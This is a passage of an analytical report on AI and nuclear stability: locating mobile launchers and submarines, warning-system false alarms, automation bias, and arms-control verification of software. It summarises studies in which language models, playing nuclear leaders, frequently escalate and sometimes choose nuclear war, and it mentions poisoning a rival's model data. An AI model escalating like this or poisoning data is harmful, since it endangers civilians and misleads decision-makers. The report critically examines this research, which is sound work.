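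*Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer secretaryrofdefenserock, collects figures from the official studies that show where the sequence failed. Pilots saw a Scud being launched 42 times, but could keep the site in view long enough to attack only eight times. In a prewar test, the same types of aircraft had less than a 50 percent chance of finding a launcher even with its exact coordinates. Iraqi launches did slow, from 49 in the first ten days to 39 in the rest of the war, apparently because crews had to spend more time hiding.

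Mark Kipphut, an American officer who compared the Scud hunt with the Allied campaign against German V-weapons, concluded that finding and destroying mobile launchers takes a great deal of time and resources. Long and Green consider the Scud hunt a poor guide to nuclear war. The United States had not studied Iraq's hiding places beforehand, Iraqi units communicated by landline and courier, and a Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25. Commanders took few risks to stop an inaccurate conventional missile. A nuclear attacker could also locate launchers less precisely, because a nuclear explosion can wreck a launcher that a conventional bomb would miss.

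### Radar satellites and trained models

Cloud hid many Iraqi launches from satellites and aircraft. Radar satellites work by day or night and in any weather, because they send out radio waves and build an image from the echoes. Some radars can also pick out moving vehicles by the change in the echo's frequency. But mountains and buildings block the view, and a stationary lorry under a bridge is invisible from above.

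A trained model can search more images than analysts have time to examine. It can look for objects shaped like launchers, compare each road with its appearance the day before, and direct a drone to anything suspicious. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expects the main improvement to come from combining technologies in this way, and doubts that any one of them would be enough by itself. Cold War satellites passed over a target only occasionally, whereas drones, phone tracking, security cameras and hacked computers could "touch" it repeatedly.

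Combining sensors can remove most false alarms, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 100,000 other heavy vehicles. A model that recognises 99 percent of launchers and mistakes 1 percent of the other vehicles for launchers would flag 99 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. If a second sensor with the same error rates checked every alarm, and its errors were unrelated to the first sensor's, the list would shrink to about 98 launchers and 10 other vehicles, few enough for an attacker to strike them all. Decoys threaten this result because they can fool both sensors at once, in which case the errors are no longer unrelated.

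### Iran's launchers in 2026

The American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is a more recent test against conventional missiles. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, an AI program that combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Drones and satellites watched for launchers that Iran had dispersed to barns, thickets and the undersides of bridges. According to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026), a crew that drove into the open without evading this surveillance could expect an attack within minutes. To Vima describes commercial satellite photographs of launchers destroyed in a canyon near Shiraz after they left an underground base and before they fired.

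Estimates of the overall result differ widely.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| March | Israeli military | About two-thirds of launchers destroyed |
| Early May | US official | About 75% of mobile launchers and 70% of missiles retained |
| Mid-May | US intelligence assessments | About 70% of mobile launchers and 70% of missiles retained |
| November | US estimate | 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half the prewar stock |

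The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) gives the Israeli figure and reports that the number of launchers had barely changed during a week of intensive strikes. The two May estimates appeared in *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran Can Outlast Trump's Hormuz Blockade for Months* (Strobel, Hudson and Nakashima, 2026) and in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The head of US Central Command told senators that the published figures were "not accurate", according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The Israeli news site ynet reported the November estimate, which counts missiles rather than launchers and may include new production.

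The disagreement may be partly about what counts as destroyed. Bombs can seal a tunnel with launchers inside, and Iran had reopened nearly all its underground missile stores by May. But even if the Israeli figure is right, a third of the launchers survived. If those launchers had carried nuclear missiles, the attacker would have faced retaliation from dozens of them, and an attacker in a nuclear war would not have weeks to keep searching.

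The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann sees more progress. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, quotes his view that Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran was arguably the first to destroy mobile launchers from the air on a large scale. He credits drones over the country and intelligence gathered before the war on bases and dispersal routes. The 1991 campaign against Iraq lacked such preparation. The comparison suggests that launcher hunting has improved a great deal, but that conventional attacks still fall well short of what a disarming strike would need. Nuclear weapons would narrow the gap, with horrifying consequences, but they would not help against launchers that nobody had found.

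### Listening for submarines

A submarine is detectable mainly by the sound it makes. In open water, sound spreads in all directions, so its intensity falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. In deep oceans, sound fades much less in the layer where it travels slowest. Above this layer, sound slows with depth as the water gets colder, and below it, rising pressure speeds sound up again. Sound waves bend back towards the layer and can stay in it for very long distances. Because they spread mostly sideways, their intensity only halves when the distance doubles.

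The United States laid lines of underwater microphones, called the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), to exploit this layer. They could detect noisy Soviet submarines hundreds of miles away but locate them only roughly, so aircraft and attack submarines then took over the search. Early Soviet missile submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to bring American cities within range. An American submarine could find one there and sometimes follow it for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the submarines they were trailing.

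The Soviet Navy responded in the 1970s by arming submarines with missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home. Those waters were too shallow for the deep sound layer, and Soviet ships protected the submarines there. The Americans adapted by towing long lines of microphones behind ships and waiting outside Soviet ports. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled that he could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. His memory is good evidence that many officers were confident, but only a war could have tested whether they were right.

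A submarine's other traces fade faster than its sound. Its steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and the distortion falls to about an eighth when the distance doubles. A moving submarine also leaves a wake, including underwater waves where warm and cold layers meet. Radar can sometimes detect these waves' effect on the surface, but a deep, slow submarine disturbs the surface very little, and winds and currents produce similar patterns.

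Data fusion could help detect submarines by combining faint signs that mean nothing separately, such as a weak sound, a magnetic flicker and a change in the sea surface. However, to detect a hull magnetically from ten times as far away, a system has to recognise a signal a thousand times weaker. Making up that difference by averaging would take a million readings, because averaging readings with random, unrelated errors improves the signal relative to the noise only by the square root of their number. A trained model can do better if the noise has a pattern it can learn and subtract, but it cannot recover a signal that the instrument never recorded.

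### How much ocean there is to search

The US Navy gives the range of its Trident II missile as 4,000 nautical miles, or about 7,400 kilometres. A circle of that radius around a target covers about 150 million square kilometres. If a third of that area is water where a submarine could patrol, the patrol area is 50 million square kilometres.

Suppose a patrol aircraft flies at 400 kilometres an hour with a magnetic detector that covers a strip one kilometre wide. It searches 400 square kilometres an hour, so covering the whole area once takes 125,000 flying hours. With 100 aircraft in the air around the clock, one sweep would take 52 days. A submarine moving at five knots travels more than 200 kilometres a day, so it could easily move into water that the aircraft had already searched. A detector with ten times the range would cut the sweep to about five days, which is still far too slow for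 a surprise attack.

The search area is much smaller if the searcher knows where to start. If an attack submarine loses contact with a boat moving at ten knots, six hours later the boat must be within 111 kilometres of its last known position. That is an area of about 39,000 square kilometres, less than a thousandth of the original search area. Tracking submarines from port or through a narrow passage therefore threatens them far more than searching the open ocean does.

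Underwater drones and fixed sensors could make tracking submarines cheaper. Horowitz doubts that they will soon make submarines easy to find throughout the sea, because small drones have limited power and communicate poorly underwater. Even monitoring the narrow waters that British and Chinese submarines have to cross would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics, as well as AI, would need to improve.

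### OpenAI's submarine scenario

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, considers what would happen if AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. By 2040, the field would have advanced as much as it otherwise would in a century, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first deployment. The paper presents this scenario as an illustration and does not predict dates or capabilities. It draws on interviews with national security leaders, including retired American officials and officers.

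Pruet and colleagues give reasons to take seriously the possibility that AI could help find nuclear forces hidden at sea. Researchers have long tried to use AI to separate magnetic signals from noise and to combine different kinds of undersea data. AI might also help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues note that nobody had confirmed a breakthrough of this kind.

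The scenario speeds up sensing and leaves everything else unchanged, but faster science would also help engineers build quieter propellers, hulls with weaker magnetic traces and better decoys. The paper itself lists new stealth coatings among the advances AI might bring. Even so, a temporary advantage for the searching side could last long enough to frighten a rival, because a navy can add sensors or new software within a few years but keeps a missile submarine for decades.

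### How AI helps the side that hides

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist argues that states can use AI to deceive each other's sensors as well as to find hidden forces. A commander of mobile missiles could use software to predict when satellites will pass overhead, avoid repeating routes, and have empty lorries produce convincing radio traffic. Uncrewed vessels could play recordings of a submarine far from the real one. An intruder could also corrupt a rival's data so that the rival's model learns to ignore real launchers.

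In the earlier example with two sensors, 500 decoys good enough to fool both would increase the number of targets from about 108 to about 600. The attacker would need several times as many weapons, and planners would have less confidence in every sighting. Jamming a radar or a drone's data link at the right moment would break the sequence between tracking and striking. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear proliferation quoted in Inside Science, expects North Korea to find countermeasures to whatever the United States develops.

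Hiding mobile missiles also has drawbacks. A launcher crew that stays off the radio is harder to find, but slower to receive an order and harder to control. Long and Green point out that using couriers and landlines instead would limit where the crew could go, and that these links might not survive the first attack. Missiles are much easier to target if they stay in their garrisons, but Bracken notes that no country has ever dispersed its whole mobile force, and fears that doing so in a crisis could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

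The outcome of the competition will therefore vary by state. Russia has vast forests and protected seas, and American submarines can use most of the world's oceans. North Korea has a small territory and weak air defences, so drones can watch more of its roads. Bracken thought in 2020 that North Korea and Pakistan had been slow to recognise the danger to their small forces. AI tracking is most likely to threaten the states whose second-strike capability is already the least secure.

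### Bombers in the open

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones. Ukrainian agents had smuggled the drones into Russia in lorries, hidden under the roofs of wooden cabins, and launched them close to the airfields. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. According to Ukrainian officials, pilots guided the drones remotely, and software could take over if a drone lost its signal.

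The attack showed that cheap drones can destroy costly aircraft if someone gets them close enough, and that distance from the front offers little protection. It is much weaker evidence about hidden forces. The bombers were parked outdoors at bases that anyone could study in commercial satellite images, so Ukraine did not have to find or track them. The planning took about a year and a half, and a plan made that far ahead would be useless against a launcher that moves every night. But a similar attack might catch mobile missiles in their garrisons or submarines in port, where many of them spend much of their time.

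### Evidence that would settle the question

A full account of the Iranian campaign would be the most useful evidence on mobile missiles. It would need to include how many launchers the attackers found before the launchers fired, how many of those they had located before the war, and how many reported kills were decoys. Ground inspections after the 1991 and 1999 wars showed that air forces had greatly overestimated their kills, but nobody has published a comparable inspection in Iran.

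Navies could run trials in which one submarine crew tries to hide while another crew hunts it with the newest sensors. The trials would need to cover long patrols, different seas and crews using every available countermeasure. Navies probably have some of this information already, but they have little reason to share it. A government that reveals it can track a rival's submarines gives the rival a reason to change them, and a government that finds its own submarines are easy to track does not want enemies to know.

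Outsiders can instead watch what governments do. If a state that trusted its submarines suddenly built many more land-based missiles, or kept its submarines close to home, it might have learned that the submarines were no longer safe. But China's growing arsenal could equally reflect fear of American missile defences or a wish for more influence, and contracts for new submarines last so long that they reveal little about whether a government still trusts its submarines. Software is even harder to observe. Analysts could count missiles in satellite images during the Cold War, but, as Bracken observes, a picture of a data centre does not show what work is done inside it.

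Even decades-old successes remain secret. The NSA's declassified history has two pages on the agency's part in the hunt for Soviet mobile missiles, but censors removed all of the text.

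## Whether AI in warning and advice makes unintended nuclear war more likely

If mobile missiles and submarines stay hard to find, leaders have less reason to launch missiles on warning of an attack. Russia and the United States keep that option anyway, and both countries' warning systems have produced false alarms. AI could make false alarms rarer, but it could also make people more likely to believe the ones that occur. It could also influence leaders earlier in a crisis, before anyone reports a missile, if their staffs use it to prepare advice.

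### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon, Strategic Air Command and NORAD (the joint American and Canadian air defence command) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

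On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's sensors showed nothing, and officers decided within minutes that the attack was not real. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip. The system constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the faulty chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

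Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Oko satellites signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Serpukhov-15 command centre outside Moscow. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) states that the alert had the system's highest confidence level and that Petrov's instructions were to report it immediately. Instead, he called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert. Petrov later explained that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that radar operators had seen nothing. He told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he knew he was right.

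Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have retaliated if Petrov had followed his instructions, so Nazir and Imtiaz go too far in calling retaliation "almost certain". Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors could have consulted the same radar operators, but they would have had only minutes to do so, in one of the tensest years of the Cold War.

In each case, people compared the alarm with a separate source that had not failed in the same way. If a trained model combines satellite and radar data into a single estimate before an officer sees either, the officer may have no separate source to compare with that estimate.

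### How much an alarm proves

A warning system can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days. Over a million days, it would detect about one real attack and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real. If engineers made false alarms a hundred times rarer, about half of the alarms would still be false.

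| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Rate of false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, original system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 days | 1% |
| Ordinary day, improved system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 days | 50% |
| Crisis, original system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 days | 91% |
| Crisis with more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 days | 50% |

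The crisis rows show that the same alarm can be much more likely to signal a real attack when war is already likely. An officer who expects war therefore has good reason to take an alarm more seriously, but no sensor can measure how likely war is. A crisis may also produce more false alarms, since both sides move forces and interfere with each other's electronics.

A second, independent sensor makes it much easier to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Suppose the original system raises an alarm on an ordinary day, and that radars would detect a real attack 99 percent of the time and wrongly confirm a false alarm once in 1,000 times. If the radars confirm the alarm, the chance that it is real rises from 1 percent to 91 percent. If they detect nothing, as in Petrov's case, it falls to about one in 10,000. This works only if the two systems fail for different reasons. If the same model interprets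 both sets of data, one flaw could produce both the alarm and its confirmation.

### Trusting the better system

The original system in this example raises a false alarm about every 27 years, and the improved one about every 2,700 years. An officer using the improved system would probably never see it make a mistake, and would find it natural to believe an alarm that has only an even chance of being real. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied (cited in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

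An improved warning system can still be safer even if officers trust it more. Suppose that over a million days the original system produces 100 false alarms and the improved system produces one. If officers catch 90 percent of the original system's false alarms but only 10 percent of the improved system's, they would believe ten from the original and, on average, about one from the improved system. Even if they believed every false alarm from the improved system, it would be more dangerous only if they had caught more than 99 percent of the original's. Officers caught all three of the Cold War false alarms described above, but three cases are too few to show that people are that reliable.

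It is harder to know whether false alarms have become a hundred times rarer. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system raises no more than one false alarm in a million days, testers would need about three million days (more than 8,000 years) without a false alarm. Warning satellites have been in regular use for only about 20,000 days. Engineers could replay old recordings with added noise, but they would have to guess what kinds of noise a war would produce.

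Detection is even harder to test because developers have no real attacks to try the software on. They have recordings of missile tests and space launches, but none of hundreds of missiles rising at once while an enemy jams the sensors. The 99 percent detection rate would therefore partly measure how well the model recognises its designers' idea of an attack. Horowitz adds that an enemy or third party might hack or deceive the software, and that a government that trusts it too much might employ fewer watch officers.

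### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how far people rely on AI in a simple military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion and the participant could change the answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, fully trained or not, and right or wrong.

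Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With an AI adviser, people with the least background in AI switched about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But the adviser was often right, so switching was not always a mistake. In practice, participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five aircraft, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help.

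In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. The estimates are 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public when counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences between the groups.

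Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and they interpret this as aversion to algorithms. That figure probably overstates distrust. They analysed about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so the figure seems to include rounds in which participants were already right and had nothing to change.

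The cadet result is encouraging about training, but it doesn't show that training made the difference. The cadets also got 77 percent of practice aircraft right, compared with 52 percent for the public, and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. They received a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the marks in a course for taking part. The design could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not alert them. Nobody has run a comparable public experiment on officers who watch for nuclear attack.

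Accidents have happened both when crews relied on automated systems and when they rejected them. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people, partly because the automated system misidentified them and crews relied on its settings. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

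Horowitz argues that distrust can follow early enthusiasm for a technology. His example is the Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loaders. He expects that once people have enough experience, they reach a last stage in which their trust matches the technology's performance. He thinks a little excess distrust might be useful in missile warning as a hedge against automation bias.

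Nuclear warning may never reach his last stage, because a warning officer may spend a whole career without seeing either a real attack or a serious false alarm. A soldier, by contrast, learns how good a rifle is by firing it, and a pilot sees many correct and incorrect instrument readings. Exercises can provide some of this experience, but the people who design them decide how often the software fails.

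### Language models in simulated crises

Language models raise a different problem, because staff could use them to interpret an opponent's behaviour or draft options long before anyone detects a missile. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models play invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear use. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the others, the models could be more aggressive, depending partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players.

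Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two nuclear-armed states based loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

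Payne also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen. The player learned that this was an accident, but the opponent saw only the result. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games.

| Model | Reached the tactical nuclear level or higher | Threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
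|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. But the measure also counts everything above that level on the scale, including threats of strategic attack, so some of these games may have involved a threat but no nuclear explosion. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its already extreme choices. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 percent of games without a deadline, but in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

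The rules help explain these results. A side gained territory by choosing a more forceful action than its opponent, and won the game by gaining enough of it. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions, so the setting cannot explain everything. That reply is fair as far as the differences between models are concerned, but it does not account for the high overall rate of escalation. Without human players in the same game, nobody can tell how much of that escalation came from the models.

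For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to choose among fixed options in 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Threats were much more common, and between 8 and 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

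The models avoided nuclear use when asked single questions with nothing to win, but often chose to use nuclear weapons in a long contest that rewarded escalation. This contradicts the claim by Nazir and Imtiaz that Payne's games "proved" AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using these weapons. Neither the single questions nor the contest closely resembles a staff officer asking for a summary of intelligence or a list of options.

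Inconsistency may matter more than aggression in an adviser. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike at least once and something milder at least once. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Models also recommended nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent) than the United States (10 percent). Real differences in doctrine may explain some of this gap, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

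Even language can affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave models a fixed history of nine rounds of escalation between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and asked for the stronger side's last move. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

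Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently, as GPT-5.2 did when it faced a deadline. Still, the games show that testing a model in calm conditions can miss how it behaves under pressure. None of these studies paired a human decision-maker with a model, so they do not show what a president would do with a model's advice. Nazir and Imtiaz suggest how a simulation could influence human decisions. If it recommends striking first in six runs out of ten, planners may remember that number in a real crisis, even though it came from the designers' assumptions.

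### How AI could make warning safer

People make mistakes too, especially when they are tired, angry or badly trained. Horowitz argues that AI could reduce such errors. Software that continually compared screens with raw sensor data could have shown within seconds that no station had detected the attack displayed in 1979. A model trained on years of data on sunlight and cloud might have recognised the reflections of 1983. But ordinary error-checking, which engineers added afterwards, could have caught the garbled messages of 1980 without AI.

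Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need eight minutes to assess the warning, and crews need ten minutes to receive and carry out an order. The president has 12 minutes to decide. If software cuts the assessment to three minutes, the president has 17. With a submarine-launched missile that arrives in 15 minutes, the faster assessment would give the president two minutes instead of none. Horowitz thinks extra time would let leaders reason more carefully and feel less pressure to act on a false warning. This benefit depends on how governments use the extra time, since a military that plans to launch as soon as the assessment is ready would just launch earlier.

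Too little trust in AI is also dangerous. If good software finds evidence that an alarm is false and officers ignore it, they lose a chance to prevent a disaster.

Communications may be the safest place to start using AI. It can look for intruders in the networks that carry warnings and orders, and could help redirect messages around damaged links. A leader who trusts those links has less reason to fire early for fear of being cut off. Perimeter might have calmed Soviet leaders in the same way. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes cybersecurity for US nuclear command as one area of continuing progress. It says that AI in nuclear operations is otherwise "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence and office work.

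Governments could get much of the benefit by letting software flag an alarm as possibly false but not raise one by itself. Nazir and Imtiaz describe a related proposal, "default-to-delay", under which unusual data would automatically slow the process down. However, the software may sometimes flag a real attack as a false alarm, or an attacker may deliberately create unusual data to gain time. A state that expects an attack to destroy its weapons or kill its leaders within minutes may not accept that risk, so the countries with the most dangerous warning postures are probably the least likely to adopt this safeguard.

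### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Inadvertent escalation, like false warning, can lead to an unintended nuclear war. It happens when a conflict grows through steps that affect the opponent in ways nobody intended. The best recent case for examining it is the fighting in May 2025, when India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other's territory with missiles and drones for four days.

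On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist camps. Early on 10 May, it attacked several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan struck Indian bases in return. Officials in Islamabad announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear arsenal, but the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. That afternoon, senior officers of the two armies spoke by hotline and agreed to stop firing.

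Public accounts support only parts of Kimball's claim that India used autonomous weapons against nuclear-related infrastructure, and none shows that software chose a nuclear target. India used Harop drones, which can home in on radar signals by themselves, but reports mostly describe them attacking air defences. The attacks on the bases mainly involved cruise missiles aimed at fixed targets. The Indian air force denied striking Kirana Hills, a site that many people associate with Pakistani nuclear storage, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation.

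The attack on Nur Khan could have caused inadvertent escalation even without AI. The base had obvious conventional value because Pakistan used it for transport and refuelling aircraft, but Pakistani leaders could have taken the attack as the start of an attempt to cut them off from their nuclear weapons. AI would make such escalation more likely if a program ranked targets by their aircraft and fuel without accounting for what was nearby. Planners could prevent this by giving the program a list of sites it must not recommend, provided they know where those sites are.

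Nazir and Imtiaz report that an Indian officer acknowledged using an AI targeting system with a claimed accuracy of 94 percent. They calculate that one strike in 17 could be wrong, but this follows only if the figure measures strikes. It may instead describe how often the software identified objects correctly before people checked its results. A single accuracy figure also does not show how often the system makes the most important error, mistaking nuclear-capable launchers for conventional ones. A system that rarely encountered nuclear-capable launchers could regularly misidentify them and still be right 94 percent of the time overall.

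They also describe AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, which they say spread on social media along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. It is unclear whether any official in either government believed the recording. In a future crisis, an intelligence officer could check such a recording against satellite images of missile garrisons and intercepted military communications, but that might take hours. Calling the commander would be quicker, but it would work only if the other side answered and the officer believed the voice was real.

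## Whether rivals can verify and keep agreements about software

Rules for warning and targeting software could reduce some of these dangers, but each government would want to know whether its rival was following them. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and every inspection was also a chance to spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

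### Enough to catch a cheat, too little to plan an attack

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals so seldom agree to limit their arms. Arming is expensive, so rivals should often prefer a deal that keeps the balance between them at a lower cost. The usual explanation is that they fear cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspections may also reveal information that would help a rival attack them.

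In their model, a state decides whether to cheat by arming in secret. The effort costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. G is the gain from having the new weapon instead of being caught and punished. S is the total value that the deal creates for both sides, which is the most that the other side could offer as a reward for compliance. Monitoring catches an unfinished effort with probability τ, and a finished weapon reveals itself. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal can hold if

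[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

With made-up values of 10 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, monitoring must catch a secret effort at least 33 percent of the time if the effort has a 10 percent chance of success per period, and at least 88 percent of the time if that chance is 20 percent. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring, and software is among the quickest things to change.

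Openness also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would gain more by attacking, or by arming to exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the agreement. If catching cheating requires more openness than that, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman use this to explain Iraq's conduct after the 1991 war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces that were big enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had something to hide. A state that refuses to open its nuclear command software to inspection could be misread in the same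 way.

Between the world wars, the great powers could verify limits on warships more easily than rivals can verify limits on software. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count, and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on aircraft were harder to verify because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because inspectors would have seen how poorly armed it was.

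### Counting missiles and copying code

The first Soviet-American limits on long-range missiles, agreed in 1972, relied on satellites that could photograph every silo. Code lacks the large size, fixed location and long construction time that made silos possible to monitor this way.

The United States could promise that a drone boat would attack only after an operator approved each target, but the boat would look the same with or without that rule. An inspector who read its code would know only that this copy contained the rule on that day. The Navy could keep another version on a drive and install it minutes after the inspector left. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does, could later confirm that a file was the one the inspector had seen, but not that the boat was running it.

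Trained models add a further difficulty because an inspector cannot tell how a model will behave by reading it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, though the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, and any trained expert could check the measurement. Research on the internal workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

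The information that would reassure a rival about military software would also help the rival exploit its weaknesses. If a Chinese engineer studied American warning software long enough to be confident that it would not raise a false alarm, the engineer would probably also learn what kind of attack it would miss. Civilian uses make the problem worse, since much the same image-recognition model can be used to detect fishing boats or missile launchers. *Dual Use Deception* finds that the tension between detecting violations and protecting secrets varies with a technology's civilian and military uses.

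AI can also help with monitoring. Software that searches satellite images lets a state learn more without its rival's cooperation, which reduces the need for inspectors. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that it also matters how a technology affects concealment and a state's control over what it reveals. Daley argues that better analysis lets inspectors infer more from what they are shown, such as a data centre's logs. This gives the inspected state a reason to show them less.

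### Why governments wait

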